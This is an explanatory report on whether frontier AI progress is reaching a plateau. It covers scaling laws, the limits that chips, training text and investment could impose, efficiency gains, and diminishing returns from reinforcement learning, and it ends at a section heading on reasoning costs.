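# Whether AI progress is reaching a plateau: causes, productivity effects and how to tell a real slowdown from hype

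## What a plateau, a pause and a hype cycle are

Large language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long office tasks. For several years, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors have released more capable ones every few months. An AI plateau would be a lasting stop, or near stop, in the improvement of the best systems. Commentators have announced a plateau several times, but often their evidence was about something else, such as a product that disappointed its users or companies that bought AI tools and saw little return.

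A firm that expects AI progress to plateau can build its processes around today's models without worrying that next year's will make the work worthless, and a government that expects the same can take more time to write rules. Both will plan badly if they mistake a change in how people feel about AI for a change in the technology.

### Four things that move separately

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The frontier is the set of most capable systems at a given date, including any that developers haven't released. The public frontier includes only released systems. Shipped capability is what a generally available product does on tests run by someone other than its maker. Productivity is workers' output per hour, whether or not they use AI. Expectations are what people believe the technology will do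 next, and they show up in share prices, budgets and headlines.

A hypothetical accounting firm prepares 100 tax returns a week with an AI product that gets 70 out of 100 test returns right in an outside laboratory's trial. In January the developer finishes a new model that gets 85 right, but keeps it in-house for safety testing. Frontier capability has risen, but no customer can buy the new model, the firm still prepares 100 returns a week, and newspapers have nothing to report. In April the developer puts the model on sale. Shipped capability rises from 70 to 85 while frontier capability stays at 85, and the firm, in the middle of tax season, keeps using the old version. Over the summer a new office manager has the software draft all the simple returns and moves the staff to the difficult ones. Output rises to 130 returns a week with the same staff and the old model. In October the developer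 misses a sales target, its shares lose a third of their value, and columnists write that AI has stalled. Expectations have fallen sharply, while frontier capability, shipped capability and the firm's output are unchanged.

Something close to this happened in December 2024. OpenAI announced o3, a model with large gains on hard technical tests, on December 20. The next day, according to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, the New York Times, WIRED, the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg all carried headlines suggesting that AI progress was slowing. Yet o3 solved about 72% of the problems in a test where AI agents repair real open-source software, up from a best score of 4.4% a year earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the model's release to April 16, 2025. For almost four months, anyone who judged the frontier by the models on sale was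 looking at an older generation.

### The definitions, and what would count against each

A plateau is a lasting drop in capability growth at the frontier to near zero. A new system that clearly beats all earlier ones under the same conditions is evidence against a plateau, and a steady series of such systems refutes it. When leading models score so high that a test no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation, scores stay flat even if the models improve, so flat scores on that test are not evidence of a plateau. Flat results among released models are also weaker evidence, because a developer may have a better model it hasn't released.

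A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate of growth that leaves it above zero. It is easier to miss than a plateau because new records keep coming. A run of new frontier models that land on or above the trend line through the earlier ones is evidence against a slowdown. Establishing one requires finding a trend break, a date after which the measure grows at a lastingly different rate, and showing that the later rate is lower. Growth can also speed up after a break. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI derives from many separate tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

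A pause is a temporary stretch without frontier gains, after which the earlier trend resumes or steepens. The same index shows a small one. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro scored 150.3 two months later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.1 in November, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 by March 2026. The average gain from August to March was about 1.2 points a month, and the gain between August and October was roughly a tenth of what that rate would have produced. In October, this could have looked like a plateau. But the margin of error on GPT-5 Pro's score alone ran from 148.9 to 152.5, wide enough for two months of ordinary progress to have gone undetected.

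Nobody can identify a pause until it is over, because until then it looks the same as the beginning of a plateau. The claim that a flat stretch is only a pause becomes less plausible as the stretch outlasts earlier gaps. The claim is wrong if growth returns at a lastingly lower rate, which would make the episode a slowdown.

A hype cycle is a rise and fall in expectations about a technology that may not match changes in its capability. The name comes from the consultancy Gartner, whose version has five phases. An "innovation trigger" brings publicity, often before anyone has a usable product. Early success stories then build to a "peak of inflated expectations". In the "trough of disillusionment", interest fades because trials disappoint, and some suppliers go out of business. Companies learn what the technology is good for on the "slope of enlightenment", and mainstream adoption takes off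 on the "plateau of productivity". Gartner's plateau is nearly the opposite of the one in dispute here, because it describes a technology that has begun to bring widespread benefits, whether or not its capability is still improving.

A hype-cycle account of AI would be less plausible if expectations climbed and never fell back, or if they rose and fell in step with test results, because people would then be following the evidence. How many technologies pass through Gartner's phases has to be determined from past cases. Whatever the answer, a trough of disillusionment can occur during a plateau, a slowdown or rapid progress at the frontier, so it cannot be used to tell which is happening.

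### How developers make a current model

Some announcements of a plateau concern only one stage of the work, so it helps to know the stages.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the model to give the true next piece a higher probability. Researchers track this with the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which is the average error in predicting the next piece of text. It is usually calculated as the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, while one that always gave it a quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026),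 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes the loss as a measure of how well a raw model compresses the information in text, and calls it useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks, such as a mathematics problem or a bug to fix, and rewards successful answers or actions. RL works best where a computer can check the result, which is one reason progress has been faster in code and mathematics than elsewhere. Pretraining loss is measured before this stage, so it doesn't reflect what RL adds.

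The remaining ingredient is the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent example. How well such a model performs can depend on how long a tester lets it run, so a capability score means little without the test conditions.

Anthropic's figures, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, make the difference between the stages plain. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, about 0.904. On AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capability index, GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. The later o3 reached 149 with a loss of 0.902. GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a much lower loss of 0.876 and scored only 137. Anyone who ranked these four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, twelve points below the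 actual leader. Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss with its own code, so a reader can compare slopes between companies but not levels.)

So pretraining could stop improving without a plateau in capability, as long as RL or computation at answering time made up the difference. The reverse could happen too. It is harder to say how much each contributed to the gains since 2024, because developers scaled up RL, lengthened the models' reasoning and used more computation to answer within the same few months.

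### Why an exponential and an early S-curve look alike

Much of the argument over a plateau is about whether AI progress follows an exponential curve or an S-curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts in almost the same way, then slows and levels off below a ceiling. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and at first double every period. One is an exponential, equal to 2^*t* after *t* periods. The other two are S-curves with ceiling *K*, given by *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) / 2^*t*).

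| Periods elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 | 6,210 |

After six periods, the S-curve with the lower ceiling is 6% below the exponential, a gap that a measurement error of 10% would hide. The S-curve with the higher ceiling is still within 3% of the exponential after eight periods. Early data therefore give almost no information about whether a ceiling exists or how high it is.

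Between periods 6 and 8, the lower S-curve multiplies by 3.4 while the exponential multiplies by 4, so the S-curve's growth rate has already begun to fall. But its gains in units are still growing, from 144 in that interval to 302 in the next. They peak at the inflection point, which on this kind of curve is at half the ceiling, around period 10. Someone who watches the size of each improvement will therefore see the largest gains when the growth rate has dropped by half.

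Real data raise the same difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data very closely. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's 15 leading models up to November 2025 and got an inflection point already in the past, June 6, 2025. They write that data alone cannot rule out either shape, and they do not claim to have shown that a plateau is coming.

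Their fit deserves some caution. It minimises squared errors in raw task length, so the few most recent models, which have by far the longest horizons, largely determine the curve. It also has one more adjustable parameter than the exponential and uses only 15 points. New data can still test the fit, because an S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The curve with its inflection point in June 2025 would be wrong if models went well past double the level it gives for that date.

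Ge and colleagues also explain how a rising trend could conceal a plateau. They treat capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model that comes out of pretraining and one for reasoning. They estimate that the base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, just after o1 appeared, and that the reasoning curve would pass its own in June 2026. They prove that a product of evenly staggered S-curves keeps growing roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last component passes its inflection point, and then levels off. On this view, long exponential growth comes from a series of separate technologies and lasts only while researchers keep finding the next one. A pause would be the gap between two of them. The mathematics holds, but it doesn't show whether another technology is on its way, which is where optimists and sceptics differ. *From AGI to ASI*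 (2026), a paper on what might follow human-level AI, likewise predicts that frictions will eventually turn very fast growth into an S-curve, but says that the point at which they would begin is unknown where AI automates AI research.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The main measures show faster progress on well-specified tasks, and none yet shows a plateau. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described continuing rapid gains on METR's tests. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) cites a separate METR assessment that put progress at Anthropic at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Researchers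 know much less about work that is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply. The best-known charts could miss either a plateau or steady improvement on hard-to-check work.

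A plateau must have a cause, so someone judging a claim that AI has stalled can first look for shortages of computing power, data or money, or for diminishing returns from training methods and research. They can then set productivity figures aside, because these can keep rising long after capability stops improving. Next, they can test for a trend break in a measure of capability on which systems can still score higher. After that, they can check developers' internal records, which may show a change before any product does, and then compare what companies announce with what customers receive. Finally, they can run the same checks on past alarms, where the outcome is known, to see how often the checks would have given the right answer.

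## Limits on computing power, data and money

The most common argument for a coming plateau is that AI progress will stall when developers can no longer increase the chips, text and money they use. Developers have improved their systems largely by using more of all three each year, and none can grow forever. Whether progress would stall or only slow depends on how much of it came from this growth, and on whether developers can keep getting more out of the same inputs.

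### How computation lowers error

Researchers count training computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, for how the pretraining loss falls as the number of operations rises. A common form is

*L* = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*)

Here *L* is the pretraining loss and *C* is the number of operations. *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computation because no model can predict every next word of a text. The other term, *aC*^(−*b*), is the reducible loss. The constant *a* sets its size and the exponent *b* sets how quickly it shrinks as *C* grows.

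If *b* = 0.05, ten times the computation multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law had about the same slope, according to Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*, but it had no irreducible term *E*, so the 11% applied to the whole loss. If a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.5 is irreducible, ten times the computation lowers the other 0.5 to 0.446 and the total to 1.946, a drop of less than 3%. The next two tenfold increases lower the reducible part to 0.397 and then 0.354, each a slightly smaller drop than the one before. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the computation, or about a million times.

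The loss keeps falling only while computation keeps growing. If computation grows fivefold each year, the reducible loss falls by 7.7% a year. If computation doubles each year, it falls by 3.4%.

Capability seems to follow a similar rule to loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models that Meta had trained at different sizes with the same methods. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time computation was multiplied by a given factor. Progress would therefore slow if inputs kept growing but no longer grew exponentially. A developer that doubles its computation every year would see steady gains, while one that adds 100,000 chips every year would see shrinking gains, because each addition is a smaller proportion of the total.

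### Chips, electricity and construction time

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's count. The leading developers can increase their own computing power faster than this for a while because they use only part of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that the share is probably under half even when the AI laboratories of Google and Meta are included.

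A rough calculation shows how long that room could last. Suppose the three companies had 25% of the world's AI computing power in 2025 and the world's total grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. If the companies' computing power grew fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it is growing, they would need every AI chip in the world after a little over three years. At the threefold rate of OpenAI's spending, it would take almost ten years. Chips also improve, so computing power grows faster than spending and both dates should be earlier. After that, the companies' computing power could grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips allowed.

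Building more capacity takes longer as the projects get bigger. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated how long a developer has to wait at each level of investment:

| Investment in computing power | What the developer waits for | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About 0.5 |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1–2 |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
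| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

On these figures, every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. A trillion-dollar cluster of chips would arrive in about 2035, instead of around 2030 on the existing trend. Training runs could keep growing at their existing pace for another year or two, because a developer can give them a larger share of the chips it already has.

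Electricity is part of the reason for the waits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the world's AI chips would have drawn more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, not counting other data centre equipment. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Data centres typically take one to two years, but xAI completed Colossus, which has over 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

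So far the figures don't show the slowdown. Since August 2024 the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's spending on computation is tripling each year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch AI assumed in the forecast. But most of the sites that opened in 2026 were approved in 2024 or 2025, so they are weak evidence of the waits that companies face now.

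Another limit is how long a training run can usefully last. Since 2020, developers have trained their leading models for about 1.4 times longer each year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if they stopped getting longer, developers would have to add chips even faster to keep up the same growth.

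A hardware limit should show up first as longer delivery times, late data center openings and rising prices for chips and rented computing power. The computing power of newly sold chips would then grow more slowly. Next, developers would ration their products or take chips away from research. The computation used to build new models would level off only after that, and their capabilities would level off months later.

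An apparent slowdown in the growth of computing power could be a false alarm for two reasons. First, chip sales can dip when buyers wait for a new generation. Epoch AI has found some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Second, counting operations can understate what the chips do. In one year, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the connections between chips also improved.

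### The supply of text

Under the usual approach, a training run with four times the computation also needs about twice as much text. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and would hold about 50% more by 2030. Images, video and audio could plausibly triple the data available for training. It is uncertain how much of this data is good enough to use.

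Exponentially growing demand uses up even these large totals quickly. A developer that trains on 20 trillion words this year and doubles the amount annually would need 640 trillion after five years, more than the whole indexed web held in 2024. Tripling the supply would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on an online forum, likewise predicts that natural text will run out around 2029.

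Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a small preview of the effects of a data shortage. Meta trained the 8-billion, 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions on the same body of text, so the largest had much less text for its size. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that the gains from extra computation levelled off among the largest models in this family and in Qwen 2.5, a Chinese family. Most of the levelling disappeared when they corrected for the imbalance between model size and text, and a single straight line then explained 95% of the variation, up from 91%. This is consistent with a data limit, but the evidence comes from only two families.

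Developers can stretch the supply of training text by repeating it, licensing private collections or using synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Synthetic data is most dependable where a program can check it. A developer can generate a million solutions to programming problems, run them all and keep those that work, but no program can check essays about history this way. Generating and checking synthetic data also takes computation, so using it to make up for a shortage of text increases demand for chips.

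If developers were running out of training text, the earliest signs would be rising payments for private text and more repetition in training. New models would then have a higher loss than the scaling law predicts for the computation used to train them. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and writing would flatten next, while scores in programming and mathematics kept improving through training on checked synthetic data. That gap alone is weak evidence of a text shortage, because reinforcement learning also produces larger gains in subjects with checkable answers. Slow growth in pretraining isn't proof either. A developer might stop enlarging its models because later training improves them more for the same money, or because the chips that serve customers lack the memory for a bigger model.

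### How long the money could last

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the first half of 2026. That is growth of roughly 1.6-fold a year. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion by May 2026, according to Epoch AI.

The following calculation illustrates what that growth would require. It starts with $1 trillion in 2026 and multiplies it by 1.6 each year. It assumes the world economy produces $120 trillion in 2026 and grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

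| Year | AI capital spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $2.6 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $6.6 trillion | 4.5% |
| 2032 | $16.8 trillion | 10.4% |

The world invests about a quarter of its output, so by 2032 AI would take about two-fifths of that investment. If AI spending grew 1.8-fold a year instead, it would pass 10% of output a year earlier. Growth at this pace seems unlikely to last much beyond 2030 unless AI itself makes the world economy much larger. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the slowdown at a similar date, about 2029, unless AI has a transformative commercial success first. It estimates that repeating this decade's increase in pretraining computation would then take until about 2050.

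Computing power would keep growing even if spending levelled off, because a company that spends the same amount every year still adds chips, and each new generation does more computation per dollar. The growth would be slower, however, which by the scaling law means smaller yearly gains in model performance.

Investors could also stop well before they run out of money. Epoch AI argues that they will increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and wait to see the returns before committing to the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Longer construction times also delay evidence of a return. None of this has yet held back the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million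 in all of 2023.

Chip rental prices would help to distinguish a shortage of money from a shortage of chips. They rise when chips are scarce and fall when money is scarce, because companies then cancel orders and leases, leaving chips idle. In a money shortage, budgets would shrink and loans would become more expensive before the cancellations began and rents fell. The number of new data centres would take one to three years to respond, because builders finish what they have begun, and AI capability would respond last. A fall in share prices is a less reliable sign, since it may reflect only a change in expectations. One developer's financial trouble may not matter much either if a competitor takes over its chips.

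### What slower growth in computation would do

Whitfill and colleagues turned these concerns into a forecast of METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which they measure by how much further a given amount of computation goes than it used to. Efficiency improves through experiments that also need computation, and improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. Over time, this gives

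growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training computation + 0.95 × growth of experimental computation)

Each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the quantity. The 0.454 comes from the Llama and Qwen models, and the 0.95 is an earlier estimate for OpenAI. If both kinds of computation quadruple every year, the formula gives a time horizon that doubles about every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. If they only double every year, the horizon doubles about every 14 months. If they stop growing, the horizon eventually stops growing too.

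The forecast then applies OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computation slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend predicts. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because more of the required progress falls in the slow period. The delays would be longer if the levelling in the Llama and Qwen data is real. For example, the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

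The result is based on the assumption that experimental computation alone drives efficiency. When the three researchers added human staff to the model, halving the growth of computation cut the growth of the horizon by about 45%, so the conclusion barely changed. They did not model AI systems that take over the research, and they say the forecast holds only until such systems begin to speed up that work.

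### Getting more from the same computation

The main reply to all these limits is that developers need less computation every year to reach a given level of capability. Ho and colleagues found that the requirement falls about sixfold a year. They first used Meta's model families to estimate how much capability extra computation adds when the methods stay the same. They then looked at the leading models of each period and counted any gain beyond what extra computation would produce as a gain in efficiency, whether it came from better pretraining, better data or reinforcement learning.

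That number is very uncertain, partly because the first step relies on three model families that disagree. The original LLaMA models imply a fivefold gain a year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no gain to 50-fold. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons instead and got about 3.5-fold, with a range from roughly twofold to 37-fold. Both central estimates imply fast progress, but neither is precise enough to detect a modest change from one year to the next.

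Ho and colleagues' figures also suggest that efficiency and training computation each contributed roughly half of the progress. On their scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year. Efficiency alone would have added about 0.30, and training computation would have added 0.27 if it grew fivefold a year, which together come close to the observed total. So if computation had stopped growing while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, progress would have slowed by about half rather than reached a plateau. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes more to efficiency, perhaps 60% or 80% of all progress.

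In December 2026, Anthropic strengthened the case for efficiency by disclosing, alongside Kaplan's article on loss, that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation and that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) pointed out that the total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that, since the statement covers only "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

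If public estimates have been too high for other developers too, computation has grown less than people thought, and efficiency explains more of the progress. The disclosure also makes a shortage of chips for the final training run seem unlikely. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 chip makers could supply enough chips for a single training run of 10^29 operations or more, a thousand times Anthropic's figure.

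### Whether efficiency needs more computation too

Yet Anthropic's spending on computation is rising fourfold a year, and final training runs can't account for most of it. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 93 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and is busy 30% of the time. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that costs around $190 million, or 2% of what the company spent in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to serving customers. Most of the research share also goes to work other than final runs. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* lists experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

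If the experiments produce the efficiency gains, a limit on chips would slow those gains as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45. Under this formula, if AI systems multiply the labour by ten, progress becomes ten times as fast when computation also grows tenfold, but only about 3.5 times as fast when computation stays the same.

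Tadepalli was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which attributed 80% of the acceleration in the company's research to AI. A company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more computation for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra computation separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Outsiders can't easily tell which estimate is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

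Efficiency could also depend on growing computation because some methods help little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026, using better methods. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. But at the 2025 scale, the old methods would have needed only 2.5 times the computation to match the new ones, so the rest of the apparent gain came from the larger run.

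Davidson thinks this distortion is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months, and computation grows only a little in that time. Over several years it could be much larger. *Rosetta Stone* compares models of very different sizes and assumes that a method helps equally at every scale, since Ho and colleagues didn't have the data to test that. The sixfold estimate may therefore overstate how fast efficiency would improve if computation stood still.

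Forethought's rough research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more optimistic, seeing a good chance that a lack of computing power would not hold back automated research. Automated researchers might choose their experiments better or run more of them at a small scale, but small experiments are bad at finding methods that help only in large runs. On the present evidence, if computing power stopped growing, efficiency gains would probably slow but not end at once. How quickly they faded would depend on how fast good ideas get harder to find, which nobody has measured well.

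The first sign of such a fade would appear inside the companies, where the computation used for experiments would level off or shrink. Next, new methods would beat old ones by less at a fixed scale, a comparison Davidson wants companies to publish. The public would see the fade only later, when each new model needed a larger increase in computation for the same gain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their computation, which would reveal the first sign. Research could also get fewer chips in a given quarter because a popular new product needed them, so the figure is most useful alongside the amount of computation customers used.

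## Diminishing returns from training methods and research

A developer with enough chips, text and money could still stop making progress if its methods could produce few further gains. Sceptics argue that recent growth came from a few advances that can happen only once. On this view, larger pretraining runs drove progress until about 2024, and reinforcement learning with long reasoning has driven it since. In late 2024, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed ever larger models, said that the field was back in an age of "wonder and discovery" and that everyone was looking for the next thing. The essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* quoted him but called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

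### Two S-curves that pass for an exponential

Ge and colleagues turned the sceptics' argument into a formula. They write a model's time horizon as

*h* = *γ*₁ × *b* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *r*)

Here *b* is the strength of the base model and *r* is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for a model without reasoning training. The two *γ* terms are constants, and *b* and *r* each follow an S-curve over time. The formula multiplies *b* and *r* because reasoning methods amplify what a base model can already do.

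In the invented example below, the base model starts at 1 and rises towards 100, following 100 / (1 + 99 / 2^*t*). Reasoning multiplies the result by a factor that starts near 1 and also rises towards 100, following 1 + 99 / (1 + 2^(14 − *t*)).

| Period | Base model | Reasoning factor | Capability | Growth over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | |
| 2 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 4 | ×4.0 |
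| 4 | 13.9 | 1.1 | 15 | ×3.8 |
| 6 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 54 | ×3.6 |
| 8 | 72.1 | 2.5 | 182 | ×3.3 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 6.8 | 622 | ×3.4 |
| 12 | 97.6 | 20.8 | 2,031 | ×3.3 |
| 14 | 99.4 | 50.5 | 5,020 | ×2.5 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 80.2 | 8,008 | ×1.6 |
| 18 | 100.0 | 94.2 | 9,414 | ×1.2 |

Capability rises two-thousandfold through period 12, and an exponential that multiplies by 3.6 every two periods stays within about 20% of these values. But the base model has almost stopped improving by then, gaining only 7% since period 10. Extending the trend from period 12 would give a capability of about 95,000 at period 18, ten times the true value.

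The smooth line also depends on timing. If the reasoning factor began its rapid growth six periods later, overall growth would drop to about 35% every two periods between periods 8 and 12, then pick up again. Observers at period 12 might well conclude that progress had reached a plateau.

Ge and colleagues proved that percentage growth can only fall in a plain product of S-curves, but measured growth rose in 2024. The fitted formula can explain that rise because its reasoning factor starts near 1 and adds growth as it rises rapidly. The speed-up is therefore compatible with a later plateau.

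The argument's weaker claim is that both curves are near their ceilings. Ge and colleagues attribute the levelling of base models to the prohibitive cost of making them larger. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw offers this as the default explanation until a better one appears, not as established fact. If it is right, base models had paused at one company for reasons that had little to do with a ceiling. Because the two factors multiply, a base model twice as strong would double capability even if reasoning methods had stopped improving.

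A new advance could also postpone the plateau. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. OpenAI stands to gain if people believe that forecast, and nobody outside the company can check it yet.

### Why reinforcement learning was cheap, and when that ends

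Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI scaling, makes the most detailed case for diminishing returns. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from the fact that developers began with so little RL that they could multiply it many times without adding much to the total computation used in training. The table shows this for a model whose pretraining takes 100 units of computation.

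| RL computation | Total training computation | Effect of the last tenfold step on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | ×1.09 |
| 100 | 200 | ×1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | ×5.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | ×9.2 |

The first tenfold increase in RL computation adds almost nothing to the total used for training. Once RL uses as much computation as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, with perhaps one more tenfold increase possible before the total rose sharply.

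Ord also found that each increase in RL computation improves performance only slightly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times as much computation for answering raised the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL. OpenAI's training curve for o3 is roughly consistent with this, rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

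Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied pretraining computation by about 100. By Ord's rough conversion, a similar gain from reinforcement learning (RL) alone would take a millionfold increase in RL computation. Developers had made roughly that increase by October 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second such increase would multiply the total cost by nearly a million.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. The slope can also change. In one study of RL methods, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as steeply as an older one, though in much smaller training runs than o1's. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget.

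Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, which came after this exchange, supports the reply. Ord put pretraining at about 10^25 operations. Using ten times as much compute for RL would take 10^26 operations, more than most of the company's 2026 models used in total. So Ord's arithmetic about compute holds, but developers have found ways to improve models without that tenfold increase in RL.

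### Longer reasoning costs more per answer

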